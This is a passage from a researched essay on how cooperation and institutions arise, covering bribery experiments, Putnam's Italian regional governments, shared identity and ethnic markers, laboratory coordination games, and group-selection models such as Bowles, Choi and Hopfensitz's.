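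In the ordinary version of the game, the leader could either punish a player or do nothing. In the bribery version, players could also offer the leader points, and the leader could take a player's offer, punish that player or do nothing. The experimenters used neutral language and did not call the offers bribes. They also varied the return from the pot and the strength of the leader. Each point in the pot returned either 0.3 or 0.6 points to every member. For each point they spent on punishment, weak leaders took 1 point from a player and strong leaders took 3.

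Contributions were 25 per cent lower when bribery was possible, a loss of about 1.4 points per player per round. Stronger leaders made things worse, and their odds of accepting a bribe were about twice those of weak leaders. Leaders had an incentive to take bribes because a point in the pot brought them only 0.3 or 0.6 points, while a bribe went to the leader alone. Leaders who could punish harshly were also in a better position to demand bribes.

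The experimenters then tried to reduce corruption through transparency. Under partial transparency, players saw how much the leader contributed to the pot. Under full transparency, they also saw all contributions and bribes, without names, and what the leader did in each case. The table shows the effects on contributions, in standard deviations. The first column of figures compares the bribery game with the ordinary game, and the other two compare each form of transparency with the plain bribery game.

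| Setting | Bribery possible | Partial transparency added | Full transparency added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Low return, strong leader | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| High return, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High return, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency helped in every setting except the one with low returns and leaders too weak to punish effectively, where partial transparency made matters worse. Muthukrishna and colleagues explain that transparency shows people what others are doing, which discourages them if the others are contributing little. Transparency can support a norm against corruption but cannot replace one. Offering a bribe was also the better choice in that setting.

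Players' backgrounds also mattered, though less clearly. Those who grew up in more corrupt countries were more likely to accept bribes, with odds about 1.2 times higher for each standard deviation of exposure to corruption. Diplomats from such countries also run up more unpaid parking fines. But players whose families came from more corrupt countries were less likely to accept bribes. The researchers suspect that some Canadian-born children of immigrants were reacting against a stereotype.

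The experiment shows that enforcement power alone is not enough, because the power that honest leaders use to sustain contributions can also be used by corrupt ones to extract bribes. We can't infer from it how corrupt real institutions will be, since it removed most of what keeps real officials honest. Leaders changed at random every round, so they had no reputation to protect, and nobody could punish or dismiss them.

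Muthukrishna describes corruption as a form of cooperation. An official who takes a bribe is cooperating with the person who offers it, and a leader who gives his daughter a government contract is cooperating with his family. On this view, a general willingness to cooperate isn't enough to run an institution honestly, because officials have to put a large group of strangers ahead of the relatives and friends they have the strongest reasons to help.

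### The same government in twenty Italian regions

Muthukrishna argues that good rules are not enough, citing Liberia, which borrowed institutions from the United States without sharing its success. But the two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison proves little. Italy offers a better test because in 1970 it established elected regional governments across the country with much the same structure. The political scientist Robert Putnam followed them for two decades. In *Social Capital and Public Affairs*, he compares the study to that of a botanist who sows genetically identical seeds in different plots.

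Putnam reported the full results in *Making Democracy Work* (1993). He scored all twenty governments on measures ranging from whether they passed their budgets on time to how much day care they provided. Some were inefficient, lethargic and corrupt, while others set up job-training centres and family clinics and satisfied their citizens. The northern governments generally did better than the southern ones. Money did not fully explain the difference. Central funding favoured the poorer regions, and Emilia-Romagna and Umbria had better governments than the richer Lombardia and Piemonte.

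Putnam found a better predictor, which he called *civic community*. He measured it by turnout in referendums, newspaper readership, the number of sports and cultural clubs, and how rarely people cast "preference votes". These are votes for a particular candidate as well as a party, and in much of Italy people used them to repay politicians for personal favours. Valle d'Aosta in the north had one sports club for every 377 residents, while Puglia in the south had one for every 1,847.

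Putnam's explanation, in the chapter *Social Capital and Institutional Success*, starts from Bates's puzzle of how people who can't cooperate without an institution could create one. Putnam's answer is *social capital*, the trust, norms and networks a community has inherited.

He illustrates it with rotating credit associations, which exist on every continent. In a typical one, 20 members might each pay in a dollar a month, and each month a different member takes the 20 dollars. Whoever takes the first pot could stop paying. Members guard against this by admitting only people with a good reputation, and in a small village a defaulter risks ostracism. The association can therefore work without a court, but only because its members already have ties to one another.

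Frederick Solt's *Civics or Structure* (2004) reanalysed Putnam's data and found that civic community did not hold together as a single trait. Its four indicators were closely correlated across all twenty regions, but mainly because north and south differ so much on each of them. Among the twelve northern and central regions, those with more newspaper readers and clubs had less political participation of the kind Putnam valued. Citizens' participation in politics for reasons other than personal favours did predict good government in both halves of the country.

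Solt traced this participation to economic development and to how families had owned land. Participation was higher in regions where medium-sized farms had held a larger share of the farmland half a century earlier. In 1930 that share ranged from 14.5 per cent in Valle d'Aosta to 58.9 per cent in Emilia-Romagna. He argues that large estates concentrated power in a few hands and left poor families dependent on patrons. According to one historical account he cites, the law after Italian unification also favoured the landlords. Civic habits may therefore come partly from earlier institutions. Solt's separate analyses cover only twelve and eight regions, so his estimates are uncertain too.

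His results weaken the claim that civic habits came first, but they don't overturn Putnam's basic observation that the same rules worked much better in some places than in others. In his results, good government still depends on what citizens do voluntarily. Putnam traced civic habits to the Middle Ages, but the political scientists Sidney Tarrow and Filippo Sabetti objected to his reading of history, and southerners had long cooperated too, for instance in sheep-grazing associations. Solt also cites the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt, who, in work not about Putnam, described northern towns so divided that neighbourhoods kept their own armed forces. Even if Putnam is right about the Middle Ages, his account begins with people who already had institutions. The northerners who supposedly learned to trust one another lived in self-governing towns, while a powerful monarchy ruled the south.

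## Shared identity as a starting point for institutions

Putnam started from civic habits, but many other authors start from shared identity. They argue that only people who already see themselves as one group would agree on whom an institution is for, trust each other to support it, and care whether it works.

This argument combines four things that identity might supply. Suppose the farmers along a river want to pay a guard to stop people taking water out of turn. They need a boundary between members and outsiders to settle who may draw water and who must pay. They also do better with assortment, meaning that the farmers who join are more reliable than the average farmer. Each farmer needs some reason to expect the others to pay, because if too few do, the money of those who paid is wasted. And they may pay more willingly if they care about one another's harvests.

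### Who the rules cover

Ostrom's first principle for managing a shared resource is that everyone must know what the resource is and who may use it. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues, 2025) describes her example of Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. In 1483 the villagers formed an association that set the boundaries of the communal land and could decide whether strangers who acquired land in the village could use the communal land too. Nobody could send more cows to the meadow than they could feed over the winter.

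Törbel needed a boundary because otherwise anyone could have grazed the meadow bare and left. The association drew that boundary itself, using land and winter fodder, though a list of names would also have worked. The villagers probably felt they belonged together, which would have made the boundary easier to agree on. But identity can also put the boundary in the wrong place. If two peoples live along the same river, a water rule that covers only one of them will not protect the water.

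### How customs acquire markers

Group markers such as dialect or dress can help cooperators direct their help to one another, but probably not for long. If cooperators all had the same accent and helped only people who spoke like them, they would at first keep the benefits of cooperation to themselves. But *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, 2003) explains that someone who picks up the accent without the habit of helping receives help and gives none, and once others copy her, the accent no longer predicts who will cooperate.

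Markers are more useful when people gain by matching each other's behaviour, because then nobody has a reason to send a false signal. Suppose fishing partners either split the catch equally or give the boat's owner a larger share. Neither custom is better, but partners with different customs quarrel. Each partner earns 1.5 if their customs match and 1 if they don't. In a village where 90 per cent split equally, someone who follows the majority earns 1.45 on average with a random partner, and someone who follows the other custom earns 1.05. As people copy those who do well, the village becomes more uniform. A neighbouring village that starts with the opposite majority moves towards the other custom.

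Now suppose people also wear black or red caps, and that at first the caps are unrelated to the customs. The table follows an example by McElreath and colleagues, which Efferson and Lalive present as head counts in *the evolution of ethnic markers in the lab*.

| | Black cap, equal split | Black cap, owner's share | Red cap, equal split | Red cap, owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First village | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
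| Second village | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Both together | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Within the first village, cap colour doesn't help predict who will split equally, since 90 per cent of the people wearing either colour do. But if the two villages mix completely, 82 of the 100 people in black caps split equally, compared with 18 of the 100 in red. Cap colour then predicts behaviour well, even though nobody has changed their cap or their custom.

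If people now choose partners with the same cap, those with the two common combinations find a partner who shares their custom 82 per cent of the time and earn 1.41 on average. Those with the rarer combinations earn 1.09. People copy the higher earners' caps and customs together, so the link between cap and custom grows stronger.

Real villages mix gradually, so McElreath and colleagues simulated two groups that exchanged 2.5 per cent of their members in each period. One custom started at 55 per cent in the first group and 45 per cent in the second, and the same marker was in the majority in both. The groups still ended up with different customs and different markers. They do not diverge if migration is heavy enough to merge the customs, if people often copy their marker from one person and their custom from another, or if they pay too little attention to markers when choosing partners.

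In the simulations, markers never stayed different where customs had not diverged. So in this model, people first settle on different rules and the markers follow. The model applies to a social dilemma only once something, such as reliable punishment of free riders, has turned it into a situation where people do best by doing what others do. McElreath and colleagues expect markers to form around such enforced norms, but they say explicitly that the markers do not stabilise the cooperation. Their model therefore explains how an identity forms around an institution better than it explains how identity could produce the first one.

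### Finding suitable partners

A willing partner may still be unsuited to the task. Smaldino (2019), in *The Evolution of the Social Self*, gives the example of Hermione from the Harry Potter books, who has to choose between Harry and the clumsy Neville as an ally against Voldemort. Both would gladly help, so her choice depends on whose skills and habits suit the task. Likewise, the river farmers need someone who can keep accounts and someone who can mend a sluice, and they all have to mean the same thing by a "turn" at the water.

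Smaldino argues that people use identity to solve this problem. He focuses on the identities they express rather than those they feel, and each person has many to choose from. His mother talks about being Jewish more often since she moved from New York to Colorado. Being Jewish did little to distinguish her in Brooklyn, where 23 per cent of residents are culturally Jewish, but it is unusual enough in Colorado that mentioning it helps her find people with similar norms.

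Smaldino cites an experiment in which researchers sold wristbands to students in a sporty dormitory at Stanford, and a week later to students in a studious dormitory next door. Within another week, 32 per cent of the sporty students had stopped wearing theirs, compared with 6 per cent in a dormitory across campus. People evidently care about being mistaken for someone else, but the experiment did not test whether wearing the same band helped anyone work together. Smaldino also regards the free-rider problem as largely solved by kinship, partner choice, punishment and institutions. His account assumes that people are willing to cooperate and explains how they sort themselves into effective groups.

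### Expecting others to do their part

Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (2011), studied a problem like the one facing the first people to pay into a fund, using a laboratory task called the *minimum-effort game*. Two partners each choose an effort between 110 and 170, and each earns the lower of the two efforts minus three-quarters of her own. If both choose 170, each earns 42.5, and if both choose 110, each earns 27.5. If one chooses 170 and the other 110, the first loses 17.5 while the second still earns 27.5. Any pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, but when players aren't divided into groups, they tend to drift towards the lowest.

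The 216 participants, nearly all students at the University of Michigan, played 50 rounds with changing partners. Some drew a red or green card and then played only with people who had the same colour, or only with people who had the other. In half of the sessions, group members first used an online chat to work out whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted two pictures. Control participants had no groups, and those who did the painting task did it alone.

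The cards alone had no significant effect. Average effort was 8.8 units above the control level of about 139 when people met players of their own colour, and 10.8 above it when they met players of the other. After the chat, players who met their own group put in 24.2 units more than the controls, and effort in all three of those sessions moved towards the maximum. Those who met the other group put in no more than the controls, so the chat raised effort only within groups.

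Chen and Chen attribute the result to players' concern for their partners. Suppose a player thinks an extra unit of effort has an even chance of raising the minimum. The extra unit earns her 0.5 on average and costs her 0.75, so she holds back. If she gives her partner's earnings a weight of *α* and her own 1 − *α*, the benefit is still 0.5 because both players receive it, but the cost falls to 0.75(1 − *α*) because only she pays it. The extra effort is then worthwhile if *α* is above one-third.

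The chat might equally have made players more confident that the others would work hard, and the experiment's design does not separate these explanations. A third possible explanation is acquaintance, since players in the successful sessions met only five people, all from the group they had just chatted with, while the controls faced eleven strangers.

An institution can also create expectations by telling people what to do. *An experiment in the role of identity in fostering coordination* (Aldama, Draganoff and Pahwa, 2025) tested whether this works better among people with a shared identity. Its 838 online participants played Hawk-Dove, also known as Chicken. If both players choose Dove, each earns 40 points. If only one chooses Hawk, that player earns 50 and the other earns 10. If both choose Hawk, they earn nothing. A randomising device, standing in for a law or norm, privately recommended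 a move to each player and never told both to play Hawk. If both players obey, each earns 33 points on average, and a player who thinks her partner will probably obey expects to earn more by obeying too.

Participants followed about three-quarters of the recommendations, whether their partner preferred the same painter, preferred a different one or was unknown to them. This is weak evidence that people can coordinate through an institution without sharing an identity, since a preference for Klee is a very weak form of identity. Participants were also no more likely to follow recommendations when playing with a computer that they knew would follow them, so a slight increase in trust was very unlikely to have a visible effect.

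### How much concern identity adds

Since the early 1970s, social psychologists have found that people favour members of their own group even when experimenters form the groups on a trivial basis. In most of these studies, participants divided rewards between other people, so they gave up nothing by being generous. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, tested whether people still favour their own group when they must give something up to do so. They divided participants into groups by their taste in paintings or at random. The participants then played two-person games in which they could help, reward or punish a partner, sometimes by reducing their own payoff. The study used 24 games and 566 participants.

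Chen and Li used the choices in the main version to estimate how much weight people gave to their partner's earnings, with the rest going to their own.

| Partner | Weight when the player earns more | Weight when the player earns less |
|---|---|---|
| From her own group | 0.474 | −0.008 |
| No groups | 0.427 | −0.049 |
| From the other group | 0.323 | −0.112 |

With these weights, a player who is ahead will give up a token if doing so gives a member of her own group more than 1.11 tokens, or a member of the other group more than 2.10. A player who is behind gives almost no weight to her own group's earnings and would pay a little to reduce the other group's.

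This amount of concern would not sustain contributions in the public goods game by itself, but it would reduce the fine an institution needs to impose. Suppose three players contribute and the fourth cares about their average earnings. If she contributes, she loses 12 tokens and raises their average by 8, so contributing is worthwhile only if her weight on their earnings is above 0.6. Her weight is only 0.474 even when the others belong to her own group. With the weights in the table, a fine of 5 tokens would be enough if all four players belonged to one group, and a fine of just over 8 would be enough if the other three were outsiders. For selfish players, the fine would have to be more than 12. But if nobody else contributes, contributing would leave her with less than the others, and her concern for them would disappear.

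Shared identity can also weaken enforcement. Chen and Li's participants were 19 percentage points more likely to reward good behaviour by members of their own group than by outsiders, but 13 points less likely to punish bad behaviour. A guard who was similarly lenient with his friends would be of little use to the river farmers. The evidence is mixed, however. Chen and Li also cite a bargaining experiment in which people punished unfair offers from their own group more severely.

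In the main version of the experiment, only 39 per cent of participants treated the two groups differently. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, suggest that bias may depend more on individual tendencies than on the nature or history of the division between groups. If so, two communities with equally strong identities could differ in how many of their members act on that identity.

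### Who goes first?

An institution needs people who will commit before they know whether others will follow. In *To friends everything, to strangers the law?*, Panganiban (2015) ran an experiment in Jena, Germany, that separates this first commitment from others' response to it, and the effect of identity from the effect of enforcement.

The 180 participants drew red or yellow armbands and played in pairs. The first mover could offer a contract or decline, in which case neither gained anything. If she offered one, the second mover could keep it, which benefited both, or break it. If he broke it, a random draw decided whether he was held liable. If he was, she received what the contract had promised and he paid a penalty. Otherwise he kept an extra gain and she made a loss. Each participant made a decision for each of nine probabilities of enforcement, from 10 to 90 per cent. A third of the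 participants knew that their partner wore the same colour, a third knew that the colours differed, and a third did not know their partner's colour.

Stronger enforcement led to more offers and more kept contracts. A shared colour had no detectable effect on first movers, but second movers' odds of keeping a contract were about 2.7 times as high with a partner of their own colour as with one whose colour they did not know. This effect was slightly smaller than that of raising the chance of enforcement from 10 to 40 per cent.

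The effect on second movers is less certain than Panganiban suggests. Her regression table marks it as significant at the 5 per cent level, but the reported test statistic of 1.86 falls just short. Her other tests give stronger results, but they treat each person's nine decisions as if nine different people had made them.

The first mover is like a farmer who pays for the guard before her neighbours do. The prospect of enforcement persuaded people to take that risk, but founders of an institution do not yet have a way to enforce cooperation. An armband creates a weaker identity than a lifetime in one village, so stronger identities may well do more. Still, an earlier experiment by Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari, which Chen and Li describe, had a similar result. Players cooperated more with their own group when both players moved at once, but not when they moved first and believed their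 partner would respond. Yamagishi and Kiyonari concluded that people favour their group because they expect its members to be generous to one another. When a partner can return the favour directly, they no longer need to rely on group membership.

### A psychology shaped by earlier institutions

Richerson and Henrich (2012), in *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions*, argue that humans' long history of living in groups with their own norms has shaped their psychology. Different groups settle on different norms when people copy the successful and the majority, as in Henrich and Boyd's model, and punishment and reputation reinforce what they copy. A child born into such a group benefits from learning the local norms quickly and valuing them for their own sake, because she then avoids punishment without having to work out each time whether she could get away with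 breaking a rule.

Over many generations, natural selection would favour people who learn in this way. It may also favour learning from people with the same dialect or dress, since they are likely to follow the norms one needs to know. Richerson and Henrich call the resulting dispositions "tribal instincts" and see today's institutions as products of both these instincts and continuing cultural change.

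There is good evidence that people internalise norms. In experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, children who had watched someone give to strangers became more generous themselves, and they were still more generous months later. This does not show that life in tribes produced the disposition to internalise norms. Richerson and Henrich say only that the experimental evidence from many societies is at least consistent with their account.

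If they are right, neither identity nor institutions came first, because each developed in response to the other. People who start an irrigation association today are already disposed to learn and follow group norms, and earlier institutions helped create that disposition. But this disposition does not ensure that the norms are good. Richerson and Henrich stress that punishment and reputation can stabilise any costly behaviour, including behaviour that harms the whole group.

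### Groups that begin without an identity

De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization*, argue more directly against treating shared identity as the starting point. In their account, cooperation begins among strangers whose interests happen to be linked, for example because they face the same predators. These strangers return one another's favours and seek out partners with a good reputation, so clusters of cooperators form. The members come to expect cooperation from one another and extend that expectation to people they have not dealt with before.

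The cluster may then build something for common use, such as a wall around the village. It now has to decide who may live inside, which gives people a reason to look and speak like insiders. Shared customs and loyalties therefore appear late in the process. De Dreu and colleagues object that theories that start from identity cannot explain how strangers become a group, because a group must exist before anyone can identify with it.

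This is a strong objection to the claim that identity is necessary. Their further suggestion, that identification is often only a consequence of cooperation, has less support, and they say only that it "cannot be excluded". Chen and Li's experiment shows that belonging to a group can also change how people behave. In one version, participants did not chat or allocate rewards before the games, so nobody had yet done anyone a favour, but 56 per cent of them still treated the two groups differently. However, the participants had spent their whole lives in groups whose members return favours, and may have expected the same in the experiment.

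The alternative also depends on reciprocity and reputation, which weaken as groups grow. De Dreu and colleagues accept that larger groups need leaders, laws and central punishment, which members have to pay for and comply with. Their account can explain how a small group of cooperators forms without a prior identity, but the second-order problem returns when that group tries to build a larger institution.

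### The cost of drawing a line

Identity can also limit how far cooperation spreads. In Chen and Li's experiment, pairs from the same group earned only slightly more than pairs in sessions without groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pairs from different groups earned clearly less on the main measure. Dividing people into groups therefore harmed cooperation between groups more than it improved cooperation within them. Chen and Chen found no such loss, so it is not inevitable.

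De Dreu and colleagues note that people cooperate more readily as individuals than as members of different groups. They give two likely reasons. Whatever a person spends on outsiders is no longer available to her own group, and each group's institutions protect its members from one another but not from outsiders. The same reasons suggest why groups may split more easily than they merge. De Dreu and colleagues expect groups that meet often to merge if they gain from each other's success and to come into conflict if they compete for scarce resources.

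This matters whenever different groups share a resource. Suppose two villages share the river and each is proud of its own customs. Pedrazzini and colleagues report that rivalry between groups increases cooperation within each group but also makes the groups more likely to overuse a shared resource. A wider identity covering both villages can reduce that danger, and states have often tried to create one. But any identity that leaves someone out can cause the same problem between the people it includes and those it excludes.

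### Is identity necessary, sufficient or merely helpful?

The evidence does not suggest that an institution requires a prior shared identity. People can draw a boundary by residence or ownership, and they can form working partnerships through repeated dealings. Shared identity is also not enough on its own. Group labels alone often fail to change behaviour when cooperation requires a sacrifice, and even with the stronger concern for group members that Chen and Li measured, the public goods game would still need a fine to sustain cooperation.

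Identity still helps considerably, especially once an institution exists. It can reduce the fine and make people more likely to honour commitments. Pedrazzini and colleagues reviewed 135 papers and found that people who identify strongly with a group cooperate more with its members, and that money incentives increase cooperation more among those who identify weakly. So identity and incentives can partly replace each other.

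It is less clear whether shared identity helps as much when an institution is being founded. Some studies in the review found that members who identify strongly with their group keep cooperating after the group has failed, and make up for others who do not contribute. Such people would be valuable in the early days of an irrigation fund. But the Jena experiment found no sign that group membership makes people more willing to take the first risk. Field evidence could help settle this, but only seven of the 135 papers dealt with people who manage a real shared resource.

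## Competition between groups

An institution may not need founders who trust one another or even know what they are doing. Neighbouring groups differ in their customs for many reasons, including accident. If one band shares its food, and this helps it survive droughts and wars that destroy its neighbours, sharing will become more common even though nobody adopted it for that purpose. Competition between groups could also favour cooperative people, because groups with many of them tend to do well.

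*The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions* (Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz, 2002) combines these two ideas in one model. In the model, people inherit their willingness to help from their parents, while groups pass on their institutions culturally. The model starts with no helpful people and no institutions, so it tests whether the two can spread together.

### How helping can spread although helpers lose out

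People in the model meet in pairs within their group. An *altruist* gives up *c* so that her partner gains *b*, which is larger than *c*. Everyone else gives nothing. Altruists and non-altruists in the same group are equally likely to meet an altruist, so an altruist ends up, on average, *c* behind the non-altruists in her group. But a group of only altruists is better off by *b* − *c* per person than a group with none.

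Suppose an altruist gives up 1 unit to bring a partner 4, everyone also has 10 units from other sources, and people have children in proportion to the units they end up with. Two groups of equal size contain 70 and 30 per cent altruists. Altruists end up with an average of 11.8 units in the first group and 10.2 in the second, while non-altruists end up with 12.8 and 11.2. After one generation the share of altruists has fallen in both groups, to 68.3 and 28.1 per cent. But the first group is richer and has grown faster, so the altruists' share of the whole population has fallen by less, from 50 to 49.2 per cent.

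The *Price equation*, named after George Price, separates these two effects. Here it says that the change in the altruists' share is proportional to

between-group variance × (*b* − *c*) − within-group variance × *c*

The first term is the gain in altruism from the faster growth of groups with many altruists, and the second is the loss from altruists doing worse inside each group. Variance measures how much people or groups differ. Within a group, it is the share of altruists times the share of non-altruists, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both groups. Between the groups, it is each group's squared distance from the average of 50 per cent, which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The first term is therefore 0.12 and the second 0.21, so altruism declines.

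Altruism spreads if the first term is larger than the second. Adding between-group variance × *c* to both sides of that inequality shows that the between-group share of the total variance must exceed *c/b*. In the example, the share is 0.04 out of 0.25, or 0.16, and *c/b* is 0.25, so altruism does not spread.

This share also measures assortment. The average altruist in the example lives in a group with 58 per cent altruists and the average non-altruist in one with 42 per cent, a difference of 0.16. The condition is therefore Hamilton's rule with assortment in place of kinship.

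### What a sharing rule changes

Now suppose both groups have a rule that everyone puts a fraction *t* of what they have into a common pot, which the group divides equally. This doesn't change the group's total, so the first term stays the same. But the gap between altruists and non-altruists shrinks from *c* to (1 − *t*)*c*. If everyone puts in half, the second term falls from 0.21 to 0.105, which is less than 0.12, so altruism spreads.

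| Share of altruists | At the start | Next generation, no sharing | Next generation, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 70% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Second group | 30% | 28.1% | 29.0% |
| Whole population | 50% | 49.2% | 50.1% |

Even with sharing, the proportion of altruists falls within each group. It rises in the population as a whole only because the decline is slow enough for the first group's growth to outweigh it.

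With the sharing rule, the between-group share of the variance has to exceed (1 − *t*)*c*/(*b* − *tc*). In the example, this lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. The text of the 2002 preprint gives the threshold as *c*(1 − *t*)/*b*, which would be 0.125, but the payoffs in its diagram give 0.14.

Bowles and colleagues add another institution, *segmentation*, which makes people more likely to meet their own type, for instance because similar people live close together. A fraction *s* of all meetings are with one's own type and the rest are random. This gives altruists an advantage of *sb*, so an altruist's payoff now differs from a non-altruist's by (1 − *t*)(*sb* − *c*). If a tenth of meetings are with one's own type and people still share half of what they have, the difference is −0.3, and the required share of variance falls to about 0.09. Bowles and colleagues exclude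 the case where *s* is above *c/b*, in which altruists would do better than non-altruists even inside their own group and would not need competition between groups.

### Wars among twenty groups

The equation shows how different the groups must be, but not whether they will stay that different. Migration makes groups more alike, while small groups that split at random become less alike because one half may get most of the altruists by chance.

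To find out which effect is stronger, Bowles and colleagues simulated 20 groups of about 20 people. Each person received 10 units from other sources, and helping took 1 unit from the helper and gave the partner 2, so non-altruists had about 10 per cent more children. In each generation a fifth of the people moved to another group, and each group had a one-in-four chance of going to war. The group with the higher total payoff won, and all the losers died. The winners then filled both territories and split at random into two groups, which kept the winners' institutions. Each group's levels of sharing and segmentation also went up or down by chance. Both institutions reduced the group's payoff, and high levels reduced it disproportionately.

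| Result | Institutions switched off | Both free to evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of altruists | 6% | 52% |
| Strength of selection against altruists within groups | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Between-group variance needed, relative to within-group variance | 0.252 | 0.127 |
| Between-group variance observed, relative to within-group variance | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| Group size up to which altruists are a majority | 8 | about 21 |
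| Migration per generation up to which altruists are a majority | 13% | 21% |

Institutions halved the disadvantage of altruists, so the differences between groups were enough for altruism to spread, even though institutions hardly changed those differences. They also reduced the amount of war this required. When each group had a 30 per cent chance of war per generation, altruists made up less than a fifth of the population without institutions and more than four-fifths with them.

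Bowles and colleagues also ran the model without altruists, and the institutions did not evolve either. Sharing and segmentation burden a group, and with no altruists to protect, groups that adopted them by chance lost their wars. In the simulation, chance resolves this circular problem. Mutation produces a few altruists, random change produces a little sharing, and eventually some small group has enough of both to start winning.

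Altruism can take a long time to take off. In a run that Bowles and colleagues show in detail, it did so within a few hundred generations. When they made mutations a hundred times rarer, it took about 17,000 to 26,000 generations, which is more than 400,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. They note that the wait would be much shorter with more than 20 groups, since it ends once one group gets lucky.

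In the model, competition between groups does not reliably solve the upkeep problem. Once altruists are common, the institutions that protect them bring less benefit but are just as much of a burden, so groups with a lot of sharing start to lose wars to groups with less. The institutions decline, and altruism usually collapses after them, until both recover by chance. Long periods of peace have a similar effect. In a run where the frequency of war varied, altruism could survive a short peace but crashed when war stayed rare.

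### A rule that everyone already follows

The sharing rule in this model is a convention that every member of the group obeys, so members cannot hide food and never have to decide whether to punish someone for hiding it. If chance raises a group's level of sharing from zero to a tenth, all its members immediately start handing over a tenth. Bowles and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model why people comply, though they suggest that a group might ostracise those who refuse. The institution's costs fall on the group as a whole, so there are no second-order free riders.

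The model therefore leaves out the founding problem as Bates posed it. It explains how an institution and a disposition to help can spread together among groups that can already enforce rules on their members, but not how a group acquires that ability. Bowles and colleagues suggest that sharing could have begun on a small scale, when families extended their own habits to a few unrelated neighbours. A small beginning would be easier because there is less to gain by cheating, but someone would still have to notice and object when a neighbour kept the best meat for himself.

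The results also depend on conditions in the distant past that nobody knows well. Bowles and colleagues chose groups of 20 because the median size of 235 recorded hunter-gatherer groups was 19. For migration, they cite a survey of thirteen societies with an average rate of 22 per cent per generation. This is slightly above the 21 per cent at which altruists lose their majority in the model, so real migration rates may have been close to the limit. But real groups tend to split along family lines, which would keep altruists together better than the random splits in the simulation and might allow altruism to survive in larger groups.

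The model also makes a strong assumption about war, that all the losers die. Bowles and colleagues intend each such war to represent the combined effect of many milder conflicts. Warfare caused 19 per cent of deaths on average across the pre-state societies that ethnographers have studied, but there is little evidence from before agriculture. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, points out that victors often absorb the people they defeat. The Nuer of East Africa, a standard example of a group that expanded through better organisation, killed some of the neighbouring Dinka and took in many others. Absorbing defeated people can spread the winners' institutions, but it does much less to spread genes for altruism.

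### When cooperation leaks to the neighbours

Institutions can also spread without war, when groups copy their more successful neighbours. *Source-sink behavioural dynamics limit institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (Hébert-Dufresne, Waring and colleagues, 2022) describes the relation between cooperation and institutions as a chicken-and-egg question and models both spreading at once. Each group of 20 people has an institution with a strength from 0 to 5. A stronger institution makes a cooperative habit spread faster among members. People also drop the habit at a constant rate, so it dies out without an institution. Each cooperator benefits the group, but each level of institutional strength is a burden on it. Groups tend to move towards the strength that seems to work well in other groups.

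Cooperation and institutions grew rapidly together if institutions required few enough resources and the habit of cooperating spread easily enough. The threshold was sharp, so a slight increase in the resources institutions required could make cooperation collapse in all groups at once.

In the model, more contact between groups made both institutions and cooperation less common, even though it could also help good habits spread. Suppose each cooperator adds a benefit of 0.18, the value in the main simulations, and each level of institutional strength has a cost of 1. An institution of strength 1 is then worthwhile only if it adds at least six cooperators. If it raises their number from 0 to 15, the group gains a great deal. But if 10 people already cooperate because of neighbouring groups' influence, the institution adds only 5, and the group does better without it. Other groups see that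 this group is doing well and drop their own institutions.

Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues call this *institutional free riding*. Whole groups free ride on cooperative habits that other groups worked to produce. The groups still differ in their institutions, but those without one look more successful than they could be on their own. In Bowles and colleagues' model, migration does harm in a different way, by erasing the differences between groups.

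The equations as printed multiply the rate at which people pick up the habit by the strength of their own group's institution, so nobody in a group without an institution can pick it up, whatever the neighbours do. Any cooperators in such a group must have acquired the habit while it still had an institution. More contact also makes groups change their institutions faster in this model, so some of the apparent free riders may be groups that recently abolished an institution and still benefit from the habits it created. This also threatens the upkeep of institutions, since a group may conclude that it never needed the rule.

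The model does not explain how institutions are founded. Only 1 per cent of people cooperate at the start, but the groups are spread evenly over six levels of institutional strength, so five in six already have an institution. The model also leaves out what individuals give up by cooperating. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues suggest several real cases, such as American states with weak pandemic rules that may have benefited from habits in stricter states, but do not test them. They advise spreading the habit of cooperating and the institution together, for example through local pilot projects that other places can copy as a whole.

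### One shared resource or many

The models so far give each group a single institution that all its members share. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) instead gives each individual its own rules. Its simulation places 500 agents on a grid, where they harvest a renewable resource to live, grow and reproduce. Some take no more than the resource can replace, and others take as much as they can. Agents sometimes copy a heavier neighbour, since weight is a sign of success.

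Each agent has a colour, which marks its group, and three rules based on Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. The border rule determines whether the agent attacks nobody, only neighbours of another colour, or everyone. The access rule determines whether everyone, only agents of its own colour, or nobody may harvest on its land. The monitoring rule determines whether the agent shuts out neighbours who harvest differently from it.

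Zandee and colleagues compared two versions of a simulated world. In the local version, each square of the grid had its own stock of the resource, while in the global version everyone harvested from one common stock with the same total capacity. Of the local runs, 98 per cent lasted the full 1,000 steps, whereas every global run collapsed, after 123 steps on average. Many agents in the local version died early on, after ruining the land around them, and restrained harvesters slowly spread into the empty territory as the resource recovered.

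The Price equation shows why. In the first half of the local runs, selection within groups favoured restraint in only 12 per cent of the time intervals, but selection between groups favoured it in 96 per cent and outweighed the selection within groups, because greedy groups destroyed their own land while restrained groups kept theirs productive. In the global runs, selection between groups worked against restraint in 71 per cent of the intervals, because other groups ate whatever a restrained group left in the common stock. Competition between groups therefore favours restraint only if a group keeps the benefits of its restraint, and otherwise it makes overuse worse.

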